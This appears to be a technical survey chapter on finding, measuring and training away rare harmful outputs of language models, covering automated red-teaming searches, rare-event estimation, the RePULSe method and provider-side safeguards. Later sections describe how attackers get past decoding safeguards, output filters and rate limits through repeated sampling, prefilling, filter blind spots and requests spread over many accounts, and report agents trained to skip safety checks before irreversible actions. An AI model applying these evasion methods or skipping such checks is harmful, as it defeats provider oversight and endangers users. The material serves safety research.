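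The answer also depends on the sampling settings and the judge. For 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B only under non-default settings. Some failures may also depend on conditions that tests rarely reproduce. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if each of m tests meets such conditions with probability ε, and mε is not large, no analysis of the outputs can reliably distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. When mε = 1, for example, there is a 37% chance that no test meets the conditions. The paper also shows that evaluators can avoid this limit if they can examine the model's internals.

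## Searching over prompts instead of answers

Most of the methods so far keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. But testers often know which behaviour worries them, such as encouraging self-harm, and want to find the prompts that lead to it.

### The posterior over prompts

Let x now stand for a whole prompt, and let p(x) be the prior, meaning the probability that someone sends it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an instance of the behaviour came from prompt x:

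p(x | behaviour) = p(behaviour | x) p(x) / Z, with Z = the sum of p(behaviour | x) p(x) over all prompts x.

This has the same form as the target distribution in the first section. The prior takes the place of the base model, p(behaviour | x) is the potential, and Z is the overall probability of the behaviour. The toy model is a small example if we treat its first token as the prompt and its ending as the reply.

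A language model assigns a probability to each answer, but the probability that a user will send a given prompt is unknown, so the tester has to choose a prior over prompts. That choice can determine what the search finds. Suppose there are only three prompts, and we compare a realistic prior with one that gives each prompt the same probability.

| Prompt | Chance of a bad reply | Realistic prior | Share of bad replies | Equal prior | Share of bad replies |
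|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday question | 0.01% | 99.9% | 67% | 33% | 0.01% |
| Provocative question | 5% | 0.1% | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| String of nonsense | 90% | 0.0000001% | 0.0006% | 33% | 95% |

Under the realistic prior, the overall risk is 0.015%, and most bad replies come from the everyday question. Under the equal prior, the same model has a risk of 32%, about 2,100 times higher, and nearly all bad replies come from the nonsense string. A search that ignores the prior and maximises p(behaviour | x) returns only the nonsense string.

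A developer who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter can almost ignore the string, but an attacker who knows it gets a bad reply 90% of the time. The prior can also change quickly: if the string spreads online and makes up one message in 1,000, the overall risk rises sevenfold, to about 0.1%. *SCARCE* (2026) therefore separates whether anyone can jailbreak a model from how likely a jailbreak is across a realistic population of users, given an explicit assumption about attackers.

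### Language models that write test questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this search, using one language model to test another. They wanted test questions in natural language, so that the failures they found would represent ones users might meet. Their prior was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, which they prompted to continue a list of questions to ask someone. They put half a million of these questions to a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. They point out that finding no failures would have been evidence of low risk only for the kind of questions they tested.

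They then used reinforcement learning to make the questions more effective, with a KL penalty to keep them close to Gopher's usual ones. With the weakest penalty, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. However, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the model mostly generated versions of one question, which asked what someone would do if they were invisible. Reverse KL training can cause the same loss of variety in answers.

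Human testers asked different kinds of questions than Gopher did. In a comparison set written by paid adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's original questions and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. A chatbot could therefore do well on one set of questions and badly on the other.

### Investigators for chosen behaviours

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write prompts likely to produce a given behaviour. The behaviour can be an exact reply or a description that a judge checks the reply against. This is amortised inference over prompts, since the same model handles many behaviours.

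For an exact reply y, the investigator q is trained to maximise

average over x from q of [log p(y | x) − β1 log q(x | y) + β2 log p(x)].

The three terms reward success, variety and fluency. Fluency here is the probability that the target model itself gives the prompt. With β1 = β2 = 1, the objective equals

log p(y) − KL(q ‖ p(x | y)),

so the best investigator samples exactly from the posterior over prompts. With other weights, the best investigator gives each prompt a probability proportional to

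p(y | x)^(1/β1) × p(x)^(β2/β1).

In an experiment on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues used β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.1, which raises the prior to the power of one sixth. In the three-prompt example, an ideal investigator with these weights and the realistic prior would return the nonsense string 93% of the time. But the real investigators produced readable prompts, partly because they started as pretrained language models, which already tend to produce fluent text.

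The researchers first take prompts from a dataset, record the target model's replies, and train the investigator to recover each prompt from its reply. As in the earlier task of filling in text, each prompt is an exact sample from the posterior, here with the dataset as the prior. Preference training then favours prompts that make the desired reply more likely. On the web text, this reduced the investigator's entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.90 to 0.40, as it learned mainly to ask the model to repeat the text. Further rounds penalised strategies from earlier rounds, and the combined investigators reached an entropy of 1.43.

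Given 25 attempts per behaviour, the investigators got Llama-3.1-8B to comply with every request in a standard set of 50 harmful requests, although the researchers note that the grader makes some false positives. They also got the model to support 85% of a set of common misconceptions and to display 81% of the disturbed behaviours from a psychiatric manual. These figures count behaviours for which at least one attempt worked, so they do not measure how often users would see those behaviours.

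Li and colleagues mostly used WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots that may include jailbreaks people wrote. Replacing it with UltraChat, which is entirely synthetic, did not change the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, but the resulting prompts worked less well on other companies' models. The highest success rate fell from 28% to 8% for GPT-4o and from 26% to zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the investigators' success may therefore have come from attacks that people had already invented.

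Other researchers have used variational inference to generate jailbreak prompts, in a 2025 method called VERA.

### Strange replies to ordinary-looking prompts

Transluce, a non-profit research lab that took part in the investigator work, later used agents to search for more realistic prompts. According to its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the agents learn by reinforcement learning, guided by a lower bound on how often a model's replies meet a written description. They found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm.

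*WeirdChat*, which Transluce released in July 2026, is a much larger catalogue of such failures. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six recent open-weight models for behaviours that a single user message can trigger. One of their methods gradually adapts prompts using access to the model's internals, and the other generates and tests prompts in bulk using only the replies. The catalogue contains over 175,000 transcripts, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour.

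Some of the failures are merely odd, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Others are dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with high medical bills that the loving thing to do was to end their life, then recommended a crisis hotline. That user's message was more leading than most everyday questions, since it described the strain on the family at length before asking for a final piece of advice.

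A search tends to find transcripts that meet the judge's definition without showing the real behaviour, especially when the real behaviour is hard to find. For example, an early judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as a match. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label the transcripts the search found, and revised the judge's instructions until its labels consistently matched the human ones. The final judge was Gemma 4 31B, which was also one of the six models tested.

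They then drew many replies to estimate how often each pattern produces its behaviour. The rates range from about 1% to nearly 100%. These are estimates of p(behaviour | x), but the catalogue does not provide p(x). If a pattern produces a dangerous reply 1% of the time, and only one message in ten million resembles it, the behaviour occurs about once in a billion messages.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, a similar search that needs only the model's replies and so works on closed models. SURF takes a written description of a failure and searches over combinations of prompt attributes, concentrating on those that reliably produce the failure.

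Training on real prompts may not make such searches much more realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a 2026 post, reports that prompt generators trained on the opening messages of WildChat conversations did little to make safety audits more realistic.

### Probabilities over random prompts

Estimating how likely failures are requires an exact prior over prompts, although searching for them does not. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed this estimation problem for language models. It used eight priors that are easy to write down, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the prompt. The rare event was the model choosing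 one particular token.

To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts from each prior. They selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 model runs to estimate them. With that many random prompts, even the most common targets would appear less than once on average.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods favour prompts that lead to the target token, but give an estimate of zero if no sampled prompt produces it. Their alternative, activation extrapolation, does not need such a prompt. Its main version records the model's activations on random prompts, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With 65,536 records, this gives over four billion artificial combinations, some of which may lead to the target token.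 Importance sampling generally gave better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because it might work even when nobody can find a triggering prompt.

In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applied multilevel splitting to activations instead of texts. Each particle is a list of activations from the last layer. Its score measures how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest competing token. After each round of copying, the method moves the copies in small steps that keep them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations.

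Whether this beat the earlier extrapolation method depended on how the researchers scored errors. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is

ratio − log(ratio) − 1,

where the ratio is the true probability divided by the estimate. A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4. This favours the earlier method, which tends to overestimate. When Parulekar and Liu used a loss that treats both errors about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. An estimate of zero also makes the original loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting the estimates with the help of the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have, whereas the newer loss is finite at zero.

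A sampler that works with activations may reach some that no prompt can produce. The reference values are also uncertain. For a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four hits, so the estimate is typically off by nearly 50%. Most importantly, strings of independent tokens are very unlike natural prompts, so these experiments test estimation methods but provide little evidence about the risk to users.

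### RARETRAP and the effect of the prior

RARETRAP (September 2026), the splitting method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, defines a prior over prompts by drawing 200 random numbers and mapping them to a 40-token string through the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. Other testers can reproduce this prior exactly, but most of its prompts are jumbles of text in several scripts with no clear request.

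The researchers studied replies of at least 20,000 tokens and replies that are almost entirely repetition, both of which waste a lot of computation. Across ten open models, each estimate took at most 3,700 queries. In 16 of 40 cases, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered the behaviour, so it was not rare under this prior and they did not need splitting. Phi-4-reasoning passed 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

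The table shows how the estimates for two recent models changed with the surrogate.

| Model | Behaviour | Surrogate: Qwen3-0.6B | Surrogate: Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Long reply | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Repetition | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long reply | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Repetition | 5.0% | 0.09% |

Nemotron and Qwen repeat themselves about equally often with the first surrogate, but Nemotron does so seven times as often as Qwen with the second. A comparison between models can thus depend on the prior even when both receive the same prompts.

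Among closed models, GPT-5.4 reaches 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an estimated 0.03%. In nearly all the long GPT-5.4 replies, hidden reasoning used the whole token allowance and left no visible text. Part of the difference between the models comes from a safety filter, which blocked 73% of the original prompts before Claude could answer them. If the blocked prompts count as safe, Claude's rate on the others is about 0.12%.

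The estimates agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where the researchers compared the two, but the researchers do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with many users can take its prior over prompts from past user conversations. OpenAI announced such a method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. They argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, do not represent real use, and are easy to recognise as tests.

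According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tried this on four GPT-5 series models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before they could see any data on real use. However, the conversations come from users of an earlier model, and attackers may change their prompts when a new model appears.

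Real conversations are also hard to combine with the methods for rare events, because the conversations provide samples from the prior but no formula for p(x). A tester therefore cannot compute the importance weight of a new prompt that a search finds. Without such weights, the number of conversations limits how rare a failure the tester can measure. If 1.3 million replies from one model contained no failures, the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2.3 in a million. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate near that limit would mean more than 5,000 failures a day.

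## Using sampled failures to retrain the model

Once testers know how a model fails, its developers usually want to make those failures rarer. Reinforcement learning is the standard tool, but it reduces failures more slowly as they become rare, because it directly penalises a bad answer only when the model produces it during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes RePULSe, a method that deliberately samples bad answers and trains the model to avoid them. Three of the paper's four authors had earlier helped to develop contrastive twist learning.

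### Why the training signal fades

An ordinary policy gradient gives each sampled answer y a credit of r(y) − b, where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. This directly penalises sampled answers that score below b, making them less likely, but an unsampled answer becomes less likely only when other answers gain probability or when the network generalises from similar bad answers. The table shows how quickly direct penalties disappear as training succeeds.

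| Probability of failure | Expected failures per 1,000 samples | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1% |

A model with one adjustable number, the log odds of failure, illustrates the effect on training time. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average training step changes the log odds by an amount roughly proportional to the failure probability p, so 1/p grows at a constant rate. If it takes 900 steps to get from 10⁻² to 10⁻³, it takes 9,000 more to reach 10⁻⁴ and 90,000 more to reach 10⁻⁵. If every step could include a failure, each tenfold reduction would take about the same number of steps. Real networks generalise, so they may do better than this example, but that isn't guaranteed for a failure unlike the others.

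### RePULSe step by step

RePULSe trains two models together. One is π, the model that developers want to improve. The other is a proposal q, a full language model that can start as a copy of π and learns to produce π's worst answers. Its target is

target(y) = π(y) exp(−βr(y)) / Z,

which is the reward target with its sign reversed and the current model in place of the base model. For each batch of prompts, the method works as follows.

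1. Draw several answers to each prompt from q.
2. Give each answer the importance weight π(y) exp(−βr(y)) / q(y), and divide by the sum of the weights for that prompt.
3. Use the weighted answers to move q closer to the target.
4. Draw separate answers from π for the usual policy gradient.
5. Move π's parameters in the direction

average under π of [(r(y) − b) ∇ log π(y)] − α × average under the target of [∇ log π(y)].

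The method estimates the second average from the weighted answers from step 2. This term lowers the probability of the sampled failures, and α sets its strength. In the experiments, the best α was usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced average reward too much, and smaller ones removed fewer bad outputs.

The benefit of q comes from better sampling, not from a different goal. Sampling only from π with the reward r(y) − αφ(y)/Z, where φ(y) = exp(−βr(y)), would give the same update on average. For a yes-or-no failure, φ is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. If failures have probability 10⁻⁵ and α is 0.1, the extra penalty is 10,000 and applies on average once in 100,000 samples. A good proposal replaces it with a moderate penalty at every step.

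The form of the penalty matters too. Unlikelihood training, an older alternative, multiplies the push on each token by π/(1 − π), where π is the token's probability. For a token with probability 10⁻⁵, the push would be 100,000 times weaker, which brings back the original problem. The researchers also tried an ordinary policy gradient on the bad answers, using their average reward as the baseline. If three answers score −7, −6 and −5, the baseline is −6, so training makes the answer that scores −5 more likely. The model soon learned to give bad answers, though not the worst ones.

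The weights in RePULSe's penalty sum to one for each prompt, so the penalty always pushes down the probability of some answer, even when q has produced only acceptable ones. The usual reward term has to counteract this on harmless prompts.

### Coverage and a moving target

Retraining can remove many kinds of failure, rather than just one, only if the proposal q covers the target. The researchers therefore train q with contrastive twist learning, which minimises forward KL. They compute the twist from the two models as the ratio q(token)/π(token) after each partial text, instead of using a separate twist network. Only q has to run while generating the bad answers, which saves computation.

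With this choice, contrastive twist learning has the same average update as a distributional policy gradient, but the two can behave differently on small batches. If all of q's answers to a prompt are identical, the distributional policy gradient makes that answer even more likely, which can lock q into repeating it. In contrastive twist learning, the two halves of the update cancel, so q doesn't change. The distributional policy gradient did about as well as contrastive twist learning in the smallest experiment but worse in the larger ones.

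The target has to change with π because training changes which failures remain. In the toy model, suppose training cuts the probability of "b, ends badly" from 0.05 to 0.0001 and leaves "a, ends badly" at 0.009. With a target based on the original model, 85% of samples would still be bad endings that start with b, while with a target based on the current model, 99% would be bad endings that start with a. In limited tests, the researchers found that a fixed target performed worse.

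They also tried a yes-or-no target that included only answers below a reward threshold, but it did worse, probably because a batch may contain no such answer to learn from. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary safety training, where a judge's estimated probability of harm worked better as a reward than the same judge's yes-or-no verdict.

### The two-token experiment

The first experiment used DistilGPT2, a small model, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an answer counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Exact measurement is possible with such short answers because one run of the model gives the probability of every first token, and about 50,000 more give the probabilities of the second token after each possible first one.

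PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, reduced the probability of bad answers quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing this probability throughout training and ended with a much lower one, with nearly the same average reward as the other methods.

This run had no KL penalty, so the model π could earn a high reward without writing natural language. By the end, π typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor". The proposal used the same first words but followed them with a vulgar word, so it had tracked the model as intended. With a strong KL penalty, the answers became varied and natural, such as "college professor". RePULSe still gave fewer bad answers than REINFORCE with an altered reward when the two had a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

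When the return includes a KL penalty, the model with the highest return still produces some bad answers, so making them any less likely must reduce the return. The reduction can be small. In the toy model with rewards of +1 and −1 and β = 1, the best model produces bad answers 0.8% of the time and has a return of 0.948. Cutting that rate tenfold lowers the return only to 0.942, and eliminating bad answers lowers it to 0.939.

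### Two larger settings

The researchers then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and requests designed to elicit harm. A separate reward model scored the answers, and those scoring below a threshold counted as bad. After reading samples, the researchers set the threshold low to avoid counting answers that were merely irrelevant, accepting that it would miss some bad ones.

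| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 135 million | about 1 billion |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad answer | −5 | −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs samples from both π and q at every step. Every method got the same total number of samples to keep the comparison fair, so RePULSe made two passes through the prompts while the others made four. It therefore updated π half as often as the other methods.

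Even so, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and bad answers. With SmolLM, the advantage appeared only where bad answers were already rare, as the theory predicts. RePULSe also beat a version that used π itself as the proposal, so the learned proposal seems to matter. Its lead grew when every method made the same number of updates.

The tests use at most 50,000 answers per trained model, too few to show whether RePULSe reduces the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the paper.

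The researchers also ran an automated attack that alters a prompt to provoke a harmful answer. They used ten prompts that the models had not trained on, drew 1,000 answers to each altered prompt, and counted the attack as successful if any answer fell below the threshold. RePULSe generally lowered the success rate, though with Llama it did so only at larger values of α. With only ten prompts, each one accounts for ten percentage points of a run's success rate. The test is also demanding, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering an altered prompt badly still fails on that prompt 63% of the time.

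### What the results depend on

RePULSe uses the same reward model to guide the search for bad answers, train π to avoid them and count how many remain. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, the proposal is not trained to produce that answer and the test does not count it. The results therefore show that RePULSe reduces how often π gives answers that this reward model scores low. Human graders, or a second reward model not used in training, would provide stronger evidence that it reduces harm.

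A response can also get a low reward because it is nonsense, even if it is harmless. The proposals tended to comply with harmful requests, but they often answered harmless ones with nonsense. When asked about the health benefits of drinking water, the Llama proposal listed metals supposedly found in urine. Training against such answers may improve quality, but it leaves fewer samples for training against safety failures.

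Making half as many updates hurt RePULSe little because the models had almost finished learning. Doubling the other methods' training from two passes to four barely improved them. With a weaker KL penalty, training takes longer to converge, and two passes of RePULSe did better than two passes of the other methods but much worse than four. The researchers expect RePULSe to outperform the other methods if training runs long enough, but they did not have the computing power to check.

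The largest uncertainty is whether RePULSe works at larger scale. The proposal q can learn a failure while it is still common and keep sampling it as it becomes rare. In a model that already has good safety training, failures are rare from the start, and the researchers acknowledge that q may have little to learn from. Xun and colleagues ran into this problem with contrastive twist learning on their rarest tasks, although they allowed only yes-or-no labels, which RePULSe avoids. Longer answers and weaker KL penalties would also give q more kinds of failure to cover.

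### Other ways to train on rare failures

Several methods from 2026 address the same problem without a learned proposal for answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* discusses one family, which maximises the average reward of the worst answers, such as the worst 1%, instead of all answers. This gives failures more influence on training, but if the samples come from π, training discards 99% of them, and the worst 1% may still contain no serious failure.

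Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, study agents that receive harmless requests but sometimes face a hidden hazard, such as a deletion that cannot be undone. Checking first avoids most of the harm but costs a little reward every time. Suppose checking always earns 0.8, while acting at once earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and −0.5 in the tenth. Acting at once has the higher average, 0.85, so ordinary training favours it. Their method instead maximises

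(1/β) log(average of exp(βr)), with β = −2,

after rescaling the rewards within each group of attempts. Without the rescaling, acting at once scores 0.47 in this example and checking scores 0.8.

The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present, on a benchmark that the researchers built.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
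| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |

Here ordinary training taught the agents to skip the check, which was worse than making no progress. Multiplying the penalty by eight hardly helped, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, which cancels most of the increase. Harm was still common with TAP, and its hazards are not very rare, occurring in about 12% of episodes on average. They are also part of the environment, so a developer can make them more frequent. Dong and colleagues trained with the hazard present 40% of the time and used weights to correct for the difference. A developer can't set the frequency this way when a failure depends on the model's own random choices, which is why RePULSe needs q.

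Other researchers obtain failures by changing the prompts. In *CHASE* (2026), the model already refuses about 800 harmful requests, so most of its safety learning comes from about 800 versions that an attacker model has rewritten until they work. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) has one model play both attacker and defender, stores its failures, and samples from them so that rarely seen ones also have a chance of being replayed. It rescores each stored case with the current model, which serves the same purpose as RePULSe's moving target. These methods could be combined with RePULSe, which can sample bad answers to any prompt, including an attacker's.

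Any such training can also make a model less useful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, all 15 versions of a Llama model trained only on the judge's safety score did worse than the original on a test of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness reversed this for Llama, but a Qwen model still did worse than its original.

### The risk of a leaked proposal

RePULSe requires the developer to train a proposal model, q, to give harmful answers. The researchers acknowledge that a capable q could do serious damage if someone released, stole or otherwise misused it. They point out that their own models are too weak for this to matter much, and that q produces fewer bad outputs as π improves. They also argue that the method adds no new danger in general, since anyone able to run reinforcement learning can get a similar model by reversing the sign of the reward.

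That reply is sound for the published method but less so for a trained proposal. Someone who stole only π would still need a reward model, computing power and some skill to undo its safety training, whereas q would be ready to use. Copies of q saved early in training might be the most harmful, because π still had many failures for q to learn at that stage. The extra risk is small if π has open weights, since others can build their own proposal. If π is closed, the developer would have to guard q's parameters too, though it could delete them when training ends.

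Sampling an agent's failures can be dangerous even if nothing leaks, because a bad action may have real effects. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give this as a reason to forecast severe failures instead of inducing them. They build on the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the inputs that bring a model closest to failure. On toxic prompts from real users, that forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They therefore train the model itself so that the forecast becomes accurate, and let each risk score influence training only when doing so would lower that score. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training against the risk directly. The method still needs a score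 that rises before failure occurs, and a developer who never samples the failures learns how severe they might be but not what they look like.

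## What protection remains when attackers can also control sampling

Developers protect a model partly by training it and partly by controlling the software that runs it. Both kinds of protection can rest on assumptions that fail once attackers control sampling:

- The provider's decoding safeguard is always running.
- A user draws only a few answers.
- A low failure probability is close to zero.

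Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a decoding safeguard such as SafeDecoding. Most people read one answer and perhaps ask once or twice more, but an attacker can use a script to ask the same question thousands of times. Some models that nearly always refuse a question will give a harmful answer within 10,000 attempts.

Training that lowers the probability of harmful texts makes them harder to reach, but does not remove them unless that probability falls to zero. The posterior probability of a harmful text y is p0(y)/p(S), where S is the set of harmful texts. If training divides the probability of every harmful text by 10,000, p(S) falls by the same factor, so the posterior over harmful texts stays the same.

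### What each kind of access allows

How hard it is to reach a failure depends on what the attacker can do with the model.

| Access | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| Text only | Repeated sampling and searches over prompts |
| Token probabilities | Also ranking answers by probability, and importance weights if the provider will score any text the user supplies |
| Control over the start of an answer or its token choices | Also sequential Monte Carlo and controlled decoding |
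| Open weights | All of these, plus steering vectors, trained proposals and fine-tuning |

Users who can control the start of an answer can run a simple form of sequential Monte Carlo even if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. If every token comes from the model itself, the factor p0/q in the weights is always 1, so the weights depend only on the user's own scores for partial texts.

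Suppose a harmful answer has to pass through six stages, each with probability 0.1 given the one before, so that its total probability is one in a million. An attacker who has to start again after every miss needs a million attempts on average, while one who can keep the successful part and continue from there needs about ten attempts per stage, or 60 in all. The figure of 60 is the best case for the attacker, because it assumes they can recognise progress at every stage.

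Simpler settings also affect how often failures appear. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. At T = 2, the toy model starts with b 25% of the time instead of 10%, and it produces bad endings 19% of the time instead of 5.9%. The top_k and top_p settings restrict the choice to the most likely tokens.

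### What the major providers expose

During 2026, the largest American developers removed most of these controls from their newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, does not support prefilling, which let a user write the first words of the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also reject non-default values of temperature, top_p and top_k.

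According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off the reasoning the model does before it answers. Anthropic's servers also check whether the user has changed anything that came before this reasoning, such as an earlier message. On new accounts, a changed conversation returns an error by default.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists similar restrictions for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The model accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no token probabilities. The November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention restoring these features.

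In July, Google (2026) deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k in its Gemini API. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore custom values for these settings. Developers report that the same models reject requests in which the user has written the start of the model's answer.

Google's newer models do not return token probabilities either. A reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* confirms that this is intentional for all Gemini 3 models. J_Kvt could still get the probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September Google limited the 2.5 models to people already using them, so new customers cannot use this workaround.

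Users of these closed models therefore have little more than text-only access, though they can still require an answer to follow a given format. Anthropic, for example, offers "structured outputs", where the user supplies the format and the company's software enforces it.

### Why providers withdrew the controls

The entries announcing these changes give no reasons, and the partial explanations elsewhere concern quality and simplicity. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1 can make the model loop or perform worse, especially in mathematics and reasoning. A reply to LossFunctionary in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* says that Google simplified its newer interface to return a single best answer.

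Reasoning models may also make token probabilities less useful. According to an error message that developers quote in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are "not supported with reasoning models". When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning. The token probabilities from one reply reflect only the reasoning that preceded it, so they do not give the probability needed for importance weights.

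Companies may also want to make their models harder to copy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it added a refusal category for requests that break its rules against reverse engineering the model or duplicating its outputs. None of these explanations is about attackers searching for harmful answers, but the restrictions still make such searches harder.

### Safeguards that the provider runs

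The table shows how five defences hold up at each level of access.

| Defence | Text only | Token probabilities | Control over the start or tokens | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding safeguard | Runs on every draw | Runs on every draw | May have little left to act on | Attacker can leave it out |
| Output filter | Checks every answer | Checks every answer | Checks every answer | Attacker can leave it out |
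| Volume limit | Slows the search | Slows the search | Slows it less, because a hit takes fewer draws | Does not apply |
| Training that makes failures rarer | Raises the cost, unless a prompt gets round it | Same as for text only | Depends on what the training changed | Fine-tuning can undo much of it |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Works unless the prompt supplies the knowledge | Same as for text only | Same as for text only | Lasts longest, but further training can restore the knowledge |

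A decoding safeguard on the provider's servers applies to every draw, but some draws may still get past it. SafeDecoding changes only how the first few tokens of an answer are chosen, so it has less effect if the user has already written those tokens.

An output filter checks the text itself, so it works regardless of how the attacker influenced the sampling. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers as it generates them. Claude Opus 5.5 has separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcements of these filters do not give their error rates.

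The protection a filter adds depends on which harmful answers it misses as well as how many. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If the misses are random, one draw in a million produces a harmful answer that gets through. The average is the same if the filter always misses one kind of harmful answer, which makes up 1% of harmful answers, and catches all the others. But an attacker who discovers this gap can search for that kind alone, and the filter then provides no protection.

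Filters also make an attacker's search visible to the provider. Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, even for customers who would prefer no retention, and a refused request to Claude Opus 5.5 still counts against the user's rate limit. A filter that misses some harmful answers may therefore still alert the provider before the attacker gets a harmful answer.

Volume limits work by making repeated sampling slow and expensive. OpenAI sets monthly usage limits, but automatically moves customers to a higher tier as they buy more credit. Its API also returns errors when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. These rules manage billing and load, and OpenAI does not describe them as a defence against repeated sampling.

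Price alone is a weak barrier to repeated sampling. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens, so at an average of 500 tokens per answer, 100 answers cost $0.50 and a million cost $5,000. A criminal group could afford to search for a failure with probability one in a million, though a casual user could not. A provider should easily notice a million nearly identical requests, but it could miss them if they are spread over many accounts and it looks at each account separately.

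### Making failures rarer

Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a failure from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶. Blind sampling then needs an average of one million draws to find a failure, up from 100. A good proposal can remove much of that protection. If the odds of a failure under the proposal are o, finding one takes 1 + 1/o draws on average. The table assumes that the proposal multiplies the model's original odds of failure by a fixed factor.

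| Odds multiplied by | Draws per hit at 10⁻² | Draws per hit at 10⁻⁶ | Increase in cost from the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (blind sampling) | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 times |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10,001 | 5,000 times |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1,001 | 910 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 times |

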